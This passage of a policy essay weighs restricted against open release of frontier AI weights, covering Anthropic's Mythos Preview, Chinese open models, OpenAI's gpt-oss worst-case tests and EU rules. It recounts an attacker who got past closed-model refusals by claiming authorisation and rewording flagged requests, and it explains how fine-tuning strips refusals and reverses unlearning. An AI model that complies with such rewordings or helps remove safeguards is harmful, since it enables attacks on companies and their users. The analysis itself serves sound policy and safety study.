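Commey's baseline assumes that skilled attackers need a little over a year on average (λ = 0.95). A six-month head start then succeeds about 74% of the time if defenders need three months on average to patch, but only about 32% of the time if they need a year.

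Commey also shows that a restriction can delay defenders outside the programme longer than it delays the most capable attackers, who may be better at stealing or copying models. Supporters of restriction can reply that such attackers are a minority. Opportunists with little skill or money have few substitutes for a restricted model, so a restriction delays them most. They are often in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

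*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether defenders used their head start. It compares 13 firms that had access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that could not get it. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. This suggests that the firms found these flaws before attackers did and that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but it does not show that their customers suffered fewer attacks.

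Anthropic chose the firms, and Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules, though Mosk found no sign that those rules changed around the launch. The study also doesn't show whether users installed the patches.

### Who defended restriction in 2026

Some people with no evident stake in Anthropic supported its decision. On the day of the announcement, the independent software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, wrote that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off. He knew that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, but he thought the caution was justified this time. He had been collecting warnings from people who maintain widely used software. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had changed within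 about a month from obvious rubbish to real findings. Daniel Stenberg of curl, a tool for transferring data, was spending hours a day on such reports.

The maintainers were describing a surge of reports that had begun before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and neither was commenting on the restriction. Their accounts support the claim that defenders needed time. They also suggest that AI tools were already finding many serious flaws, which makes it harder to argue that withholding one model would contain the problem.

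The security expert Bruce Schneier was more ambivalent. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) called the announcement a publicity exercise but agreed with those alarmed about the underlying problem. He thought defenders had an advantage for the moment, because an AI can find and fix a flaw more easily than it can find one and build a working attack. He expected this advantage to shrink as stronger models reached the public, which gives defenders a reason to hurry. thezvi defended the restriction without such reservations, arguing that it was necessary and that every alternative was much worse.

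### When each model is only a small advance

Staged release is less useful when a new model is barely better than those already on the market. If the developer also tests the model well before release, builds strong safeguards and monitors use, it may learn little more from a restricted first stage. This objection is fairly persuasive for routine releases. It is weaker when the tests or safeguards are poor, or when models are so close to a dangerous threshold that even a small improvement could make catastrophic misuse possible.

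Supporters of the Mythos restriction reply that this advance was large. thezvi cites an Anthropic test in which Opus 4.6 exploited flaws less than 1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for Mythos Preview. The gap was smaller for finding flaws. Schneier noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's discoveries with older, cheaper public models. The case for restriction therefore rests mainly on the model's ability to build attacks.

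The game-theoretic study partly supports the objection. For the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the smallest advance in the study, a head start was the best policy in 80% of simulations and prevented 14% of attacks. For the step to Mythos Preview, it was best in 95% and prevented 23%. A head start was usually worthwhile even for the smaller advance, but its benefit was lower and less certain, so a modest increase in the losses from delay could cancel it.

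### Who gets protected first

Restricting access also lets a private company decide whose software becomes safer first. All of Anthropic's launch partners were headquartered in the United States, and its terms excluded firms controlled from China or Russia. Mosk concludes that the restriction made software security more unequal between countries. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' products did not get the model either. IAPS noted in April that Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, which make control systems for power grids and factories, appeared to be missing. It also noted that many open-source maintainers lacked the money to benefit.

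OpenAI made a similar objection a week after Anthropic's announcement, while expanding its own trusted access programme. It wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams through identity checks and published criteria, and to automate more of the process over time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

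In practice the two companies' approaches were more alike than this suggests. OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model for security work, only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also began as a limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Identity checks let in more defenders and leave less to personal judgement, but they establish an applicant's identity more reliably than the applicant's intentions.

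Supporters of a small first group reply that protection spreads beyond its members. When Microsoft or Apple repairs an operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries that Anthropic excludes. This is why *Asymmetry by Design* suggests giving priority to defenders whose work protects others. Mosk also found that outside researchers who had worked only on the partners' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. So firms without Mythos Preview got more help from human experts, though probably not enough to make up for lacking the model.

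None of this gives the excluded firms a say in the decision. Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers, and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for who gets which capabilities. Anthropic itself chose the partners for Project Glasswing.

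## The case for releasing weights openly

A developer that restricts a model chooses who gets it, and the people it leaves out have no say. With open weights, anyone can download the model, so nobody makes that choice. In July 2026, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of releasing weights openly. Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Google signed it, although OpenAI and Google keep their own strongest models closed. Anthropic did not sign it. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open weights because they sell chips, rent out computing or build products on models that other companies paid to train.

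### What users gain

A hospital or bank that has a model's weights can run the model on its own machines and keep its data there, which no longer always requires a data centre. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

Open models are also cheap. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. It pays for the computing but has paid Alibaba nothing. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between Airbnb and its guests and hosts.

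A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer or a government later decides to withdraw it, whereas Fable 5 stopped working after the US order of 12 June. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, warns that countries may turn to Chinese models if the United States can cut off American ones at will. Users of downloaded models still rely on the developer for the next version, however, and replacing a model can be slow. The delivery company DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system.

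Researchers need weights to study how a model works inside. Kapoor and colleagues write that a closed model's safety filters can block legitimate experiments, such as simulations of online behavior that include toxic speech. Companies also regularly retire closed models, and then nobody can repeat experiments that used them. But to trace a bias to its origin or check whether a model was trained on the test questions, researchers also need the training data, which developers seldom release with the weights.

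Outside scrutiny of open weights is valuable because the developer cannot choose the testers or stop them from publishing. The July letter compares open models to open-source software, in which many readers find and fix flaws. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its weights the way a programmer reads source code, so outside scrutiny consists mostly of testing. A person who finds a dangerous behaviour also cannot repair the copies other people have downloaded.

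### Power over what models do

The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do. Kapoor and colleagues object to this because people increasingly depend on such models for information, and argue that open weights let others set different rules.

At the launch of Fable 5, for example, Anthropic's safeguards passed some requests to the older model Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told users about the switch unless a request looked like distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Researchers complained that the undisclosed switches misled customers and hampered work on open models. Anthropic apologised and made them visible on 11 June. The Stimson Center also notes that the government's order the next day followed a public clash over military use of Claude. It worries that officials could use safety controls to discipline companies, but does not show that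 they did so here.

Dependence on a few closed models also creates single points of failure. Kapoor and colleagues compare this risk to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that put a huge number of computers at risk in 2018 because so many used the same makers' processors. Open models should reduce the risk, since users can adapt them in different ways, but many adapted versions derive from the same original. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face alone. A flaw in the original Qwen could persist in many of them.

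Publishing weights does less to spread the ability to build models. At early-2024 prices, the computing needed to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million, and Kapoor and colleagues did not expect open models to reduce a few companies' control over chips and computing. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University study, examines the same problem in poorer countries. An open licence is of little use to people who lack the computing power, data and skills to run the model.

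### The marginal risk framework

Supporters of open weights generally accept that people will misuse them. The July letter includes the phrase "real and distinct risks". The dispute is about how much risk open weights add. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing this, adapted from a method security specialists use to analyse threats. One of their worked examples was the automated search for software flaws, an ability that Anthropic later cited when it withheld Mythos Preview.

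| Step | Their answer for automated flaw-finding, early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or state-backed attackers use a model to find flaws they can exploit |
| Existing risk without open models | Already substantial: attackers need only one flaw, and they have long had free tools that search automatically |
| Existing defences | Several layers of protection, so that one flaw is not enough; defenders search with the same tools; companies pay people who report flaws |
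| Evidence that open models add risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way; a closed model's developer can watch its users but may not be able to tell attackers from defenders |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | Fairly good: models also improve defenders' tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them; better models do not upset the balance between attack and defence |

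They concluded that the marginal risk was low. But when they applied the same steps to sexual images made of people without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk and no good defence.

Kapoor and colleagues then examined seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. In a summary for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), they singled out an MIT study of biological risk that had not compared open models with closed ones or with a web search. They said the six studies had not shown an increase in risk, but did not say the studies were wrong.

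This was a fair criticism of the case for restriction, but weak evidence of danger does not show that open release is safe. The evidence for the benefits was also thin. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy and had to infer their value from research on open science and open-source software. With so little evidence on either side, the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove their case, as it did between OpenAI and the Grover team in 2019. Kapoor and colleagues' framework cannot settle that. They acknowledge that it provides no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not cover unforeseen dangers.

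### The same threat in 2026

Two of the answers in the table need revising. In 2024, no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open model. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, the attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

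The case shows that attackers use open models, but it does not show that open weights changed the outcome. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He had modest skills and told the models that his targets had authorised the work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got his answer by rewording the request. This supports the 2024 suspicion that developers of closed models would struggle to tell attackers from defenders. The more often closed models fail in this way, the less risk an equally capable open model adds. Uren thinks the man could now do the same with an open Qwen model on his own computer.

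The last row of the table has changed more. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. According to the House report, an American AI developer found in September 2026 that the Chinese company Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. The report adds that anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. The American developer has an interest in stressing the danger of a free competitor, but the US standards institute NIST also called the Zhipu model the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date.

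Defenders with access to Mythos Preview therefore had better tools than users of open models, but not for long. Building exploits is also a different threat from finding flaws, and Kapoor and colleagues had warned against treating all computer security threats as one. Their "low" rating applied to finding flaws with 2024 models, and extending it to exploits in 2026 would require repeating the analysis.

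### Spending on resilience instead

The Stimson Center essay's main argument against restriction is that a government or company that concentrates on keeping a model away from attackers has less money and attention for repairing software and strengthening networks. The Center expects open models to match Mythos Preview within about a year, so it sees access controls as a short-term measure, whereas a well-defended network is also protected against later models. It recommends faster patching, more money for the organisations that do it, and security software that recognises an intruder's behaviour even when the flaw being exploited is unknown.

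The think tank cites, as evidence of neglect, the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million in 2027 from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks. This shows that the government was underfunding defence, but not that restriction was the cause. Keeping a model on a company's servers costs the government very little, and Anthropic gave defenders free use of the model it restricted. The argument about attention is more convincing. According to the think tank, the president's executive order of 2 June set up federal screening of new frontier models but was vague about improving security.

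Building resilience takes time, which restricting a model may provide. In the spring of 2026, fixes already lagged far behind discoveries of flaws. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers could have started exploiting the unfixed flaws immediately. The Stimson Center largely accepts this, saying that temporary restriction "may have been the right choice for Mythos", but objects to making it a lasting solution. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle", but even if defenders eventually lose it, a six-month delay can still help them.

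The resilience argument is mostly about what should happen during a restriction and how soon it should end. If nobody pays for repairs in the meantime, the delay achieves little. The argument also applies only to harms that people can defend against, so it offers little to victims of fake sexual images.

Organisations outside the restricted programme also have reason to want open weights, because they need a model about as good as the attackers' to test their own systems, and an open one is often the only one they can get. Attackers get the model on the same day, however, so open weights remove the defenders' disadvantage but don't give them a head start.

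### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, says most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day Kimi K3 had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for front-end coding, which is programming the parts of a website that users see. The ranking covers only one skill, but no Chinese model had led it before.

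Cheung and Wang explain that releasing weights openly suits China because its companies have far less computing power than their American rivals, and publishing weights lets developers around the world help improve the models. It also lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to the models. Companies have their own reasons too. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek published R1. One of its directors, Li Zixuan, said that publishing made the company famous and brought in paying customers, and that Americans would not have trusted a Chinese company's API.

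Some Chinese developers withhold model weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba publishes most of the Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Chinese media reported that Alibaba's engineers wanted to release everything, while its managers cared more about revenue. The government may also impose limits. The Ministry of Commerce has met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting the most advanced models. Chinese legal scholars have proposed that developers publish basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones closed.

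Meta, whose Llama models made it the best-known American publisher of weights, now publishes some models and withholds its best. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes the October release of Muse Spark Open as a change of direction after a closed period. The licence sets limited commercial terms, and Meta withheld a stronger model, Muse Wonder. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. The French company Mistral has published Large 4, which has a trillion weights.

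American companies have come to rely on Chinese open models. DoorDash told House investigators that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each. The House report concludes that no American open model offered businesses the price and performance they wanted. Spending figures do not measure how widely these models are used, because users pay the developer nothing.

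### American policy

In 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but exempted published weights. President Trump rescinded Biden's order that month, and his administration later withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang find that the United States now has no legal tool for controlling weights.

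The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan favoured open models, which RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* calls a shift for the United States. After Mythos Preview, the White House drew up a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the scheme who said it would not apply to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report based on American coverage, adds that officials might review an open model later if its abilities jumped. The White House had not published the scheme by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says outsiders do not know what range of models it covers.

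The reported exemption is odd from a safety point of view, because the government would test closed models, which their developers can withdraw, but not open models, which nobody can recall. In August, officials could have defended the exemption by saying that open models were less capable than the best closed ones. Zhipu's September release weakened that defense, although a scheme for American developers would not have covered Zhipu anyway.

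In July, the Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026) said that Kimi K3 had prompted talk in Washington of banning or severely limiting models like it, and that technology companies objected. The House report of 20 November targets Chinese models rather than open weights in general. Its chairmen compare them to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including that Congress bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and support an American open-weight initiative. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade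 group, made that appeal on 2 December.

The chairmen's position addresses the worry about depending on China better than the worry about hacking. They warn that users can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model because its weights are public, but users could do the same to an equally capable American model with public weights.

### Whether past publishers must explain themselves

Reporters and developers now expect an explanation from a company that used to publish its best models. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) highlighted the company's refusal to say whether it would release the weights. Kitson contrasts Meta's policy with Mark Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The expectation is informal, and publishing one model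 creates no duty to publish the next. *Beyond the Binary* argues that precedent is a bad reason for openness because each release should depend on evidence that the particular model is safe.

When a developer cites security, outsiders may want to check the claim. Meta says that Muse Spark Open received extra safety training and met its internal thresholds for release, and it published detailed results. But in 2025 it published no assessment of Llama 4 against its own rules, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Meta has published no performance data for Muse Wonder, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model would fail the thresholds that Muse Spark Open met or whether Meta is keeping it closed for commercial reasons.

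## The case for setting conditions on open weights

Meta defended the release of Muse Spark Open by saying that the model had met its internal thresholds. Some researchers want to require this kind of justification. Under their rule, a developer could publish a model's weights only after showing that this particular model was safe enough, and would otherwise have to restrict access. Supporters accept that open weights have large benefits, but they want the evidence before release because nobody can recall weights once they are published. The rule's effect would depend heavily on what counts as evidence and who judges it.

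### Three proposals

| Proposal | What it measures | Who decides | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Binary* | Evidence of safety against specific threats | Developers, using thresholds from government safety institutes | Open download for most models; vetted download or a sandbox above the threshold; otherwise no release |
| MAIAM, by Toh and Jain | Capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose together with safety record | Preferably an independent body | Tier 1 (learning): open weights. Tier 2 (exploration): open or gated weights. Tier 3 (frontier): vetted organisations only, no public weights |
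| Threat-actor profiling, by Zhang | The attackers a safety test is supposed to represent | Developers, with an outside auditor | Nothing by itself; it makes test results easier to interpret |

*Beyond the Binary* suggests that the safety institutes use safety cases, in which a developer states exactly what it claims about a model and backs each claim with evidence and argument. A model that exceeds the threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. They could download the weights or use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that does not give them the weights. Allowing downloads is the weak part of this plan, since the weights could leak.

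Toh and Jain rate a model on four scales and give it the highest tier that any of them indicates:

T = max{T(capability), T(autonomy), T(field of use), T(purpose and safety)}.

A developer therefore cannot get a powerful model into Tier 1 by calling it an educational tool. Autonomy has its own five levels, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources or change how it is deployed. The two highest levels push a model towards Tier 3 even if its other abilities are moderate.

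This makes MAIAM stricter than a rule that openness should follow from demonstrated safety. Good test results can improve the terms of access within Tier 3, but they cannot qualify a frontier model for open weights. The tier also covers models "at or near the frontier", and because the frontier advances, a model could drop to Tier 2 when its rivals improve, even if it is as dangerous as before.

Zhang examines what a safety test assumes about the attacker, but does not address release policy. Zhang describes attackers by their skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. One example is a radicalised microbiology graduate working alone in a university laboratory with little money. This person already knows the biology, so a useful test would measure how much the model helps with planning. A small criminal gang with some money but little knowledge of its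 target would need facts, so it would call for a different test.

Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of 12 developers and found that they vary widely in how they describe attackers. The start-up Magic specifies a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others write only "terrorists" or mention no attacker. DeepSeek and other major open-weight developers have mostly not published such descriptions. Under Zhang's plan, developers would record the attacker's profile before a test, and an auditor would check that the test matched it.

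The proposals can be combined, since a safety case needs a description of the attacker. But none of them includes a threshold for unacceptable danger.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Chief executive Sam Altman told Fortune (2025) that the company wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible". The larger of its two versions, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion weights and runs on a single data-centre chip.

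OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model twice. In June, Altman said the delay was due to "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'*. On 11 July, a week before the new date, OpenAI postponed the release again. Gizmodo quotes Altman as saying that the company needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out. He did not say what result would end the delay. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, 25 days later.

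Developers of open models had usually tested how often the published version refused harmful requests. These tests are a poor measure of what attackers could do, because attackers can retrain the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated an attack in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

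OpenAI wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring the model to "High" capability, as defined in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI also asked about marginal risk, meaning whether the release would make open models much more capable in biology than they already were.

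The retrained model almost never refused, and it kept its general abilities. The published version had scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it always refused. The retrained model did better than human experts on those questions, but worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It roughly matched o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and was weaker than o3 on the company's other biology tests.

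Retraining improved the model's hacking ability very little. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level security challenges. None of the models tested could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field.

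The comparison with other open models depended more on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than R1. While OpenAI was still testing, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and both were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It had not retrained the rival models, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become, which strengthens its conclusion.

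Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on such comparisons alone. A series of open releases could reach High in small steps, a problem that also affected the staged release of GPT-2. gpt-oss may also have been only narrowly below High. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted that o3 was close to OpenAI's threshold and had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's judgement that gpt-oss was below High thus depended heavily on the model's weakness at finding such errors.

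### What the outside reviewers could do

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods and results. It did not ask them to repeat the test because, it said in a later post on external testing, the retraining required so many resources. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. For example, it added training material on laboratory errors and created a new test from procedures that were not available online. It rejected a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, arguing that this would leave a major gap.

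The review improved the test, but it was not an independent verdict on the release. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the research paper.

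### Safeguards that survive publication

A worst-case test measures what an attacker could do with a model. Developers would also like to build in protection that an attacker cannot easily remove. Attackers can easily remove refusals, and so far they can also easily reverse unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best tamper-resistant versions withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. Attackers can also edit the weights directly or merge the model with another one. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), current safeguards typically fail when testers try the full range of these methods.

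Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models with 6.9 billion weights each, some trained on filtered data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. Undoing it takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added after the main training.

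The same study tested filtering on biological models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, leaving various groups of viral proteins out of the training data. In models with at least 35 million weights, this worsened performance on viral proteins without harming performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because larger models are usually more capable.

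Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user puts in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* found that it helps to add circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it begins to produce harmful material.

Mild filtering of training data may achieve little. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biological knowledge and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and found no clear difference in biology.

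Hacking ability may be harder to filter out than biological knowledge. In the security tests, gpt-oss mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Developers want to fix these weaknesses anyway, because they also make a model worse at ordinary programming. Filtering is therefore a more plausible protection against biological misuse than against the kind of hacking ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

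### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act exempts all but the most powerful open models from some of its requirements. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. A developer is exempt from the documentation and information duties if it publishes the weights, along with details of the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. The copyright and training-data duties still apply.

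The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though developers can contest this. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply whether or not the weights are public, and the Act does not forbid publication. Some are hard to fulfil for copies the developer cannot see. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the EU's voluntary code of practice recognises this problem and encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release and on warning later users about risks.

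Toh and Jain consider the amount of computing used in training a coarse measure, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. For example, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b, the best-tested open model, took 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia's H100 chips. If the chips ran at about 40% of their peak speed, which is typical, the training took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU threshold. On that estimate, the Act would not have presumed that the model posed a systemic risk, and OpenAI's worst-case test went beyond what the law required.

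### Modified copies

An evaluation covers one version of a model, but users soon produce altered versions that nobody has evaluated. Toh and Jain base their case against open frontier weights largely on this. OpenAI's test partly addresses the problem because it covered the kind of altered copy the company feared.

But such a test covers only the changes its designers think of and have the resources to try. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged using fairly small sets of training material and simple tools, so a determined attacker might get further. METR notes that the test did not cover a better-funded organisation, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model for its own work and then published the result. Attackers can also use methods invented years after the release. The *Singapore Consensus* says it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

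Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". This is a serious problem for a rule that requires developers to demonstrate safety. A developer can only show that a capable team with a stated budget failed to make the model dangerous using the methods of the time. That is useful evidence if the model is far below the threshold, but much weaker evidence if it is close.

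### Who sets the threshold

METR urged OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were or how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most tests, but without the criteria they cannot check how far either model was below High.

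Developers also reach decisions that are hard to compare. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts Anthropic with DeepSeek. Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for weapons development, while DeepSeek's open R1 model scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so both companies may have been right, but outsiders could not tell without common standards.

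METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same across models, but recognises that this is difficult when better tests appear. An early version of ProtocolQA, for example, had overestimated what models could do. As a compromise, METR suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly but disclose them before testing begins. Developers would still choose their own standards but could no longer adjust them after seeing the results. Toh and Jain would give the decision to an independent body, which would need experts and access to the models.

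### Developers who ignore the conditions

Few developers have accepted conditions as demanding as those OpenAI set for gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for harmful uses. Toh and Jain concede that weights will leak and that some developers will publish regardless. They expect tiers to slow the spread of frontier models and make it more expensive, but not to end it.

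A developer that ignores the conditions can also weaken them for others. When Alibaba and Moonshot published stronger models in 2025, the marginal risk of gpt-oss fell. If every company compares its model with the best one already available, the least cautious publisher sets the standard. A fixed threshold avoids this, but respecting it achieves less once a rival has published a model that exceeds it. Zhipu's September 2026 release may already have had this effect in hacking.

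Legislation can cover more developers than voluntary promises do. The AI Act applies to Chinese and American developers that offer their models in the EU, but it cannot stop an attacker from downloading the weights elsewhere. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They wrote that safe releases would then probably require new ways to prevent harmful retraining, as well as more investment in society's defences. Until such methods work, a developer that keeps to the conditions will have to stop publishing its strongest models.

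## The charge that restriction is publicity

A developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous also advertises that the model is powerful. Critics of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement said it was made largely for this publicity. If a company would announce the same restriction without believing the model was dangerous, outsiders cannot treat the announcement as evidence of danger.

### The sceptics' case

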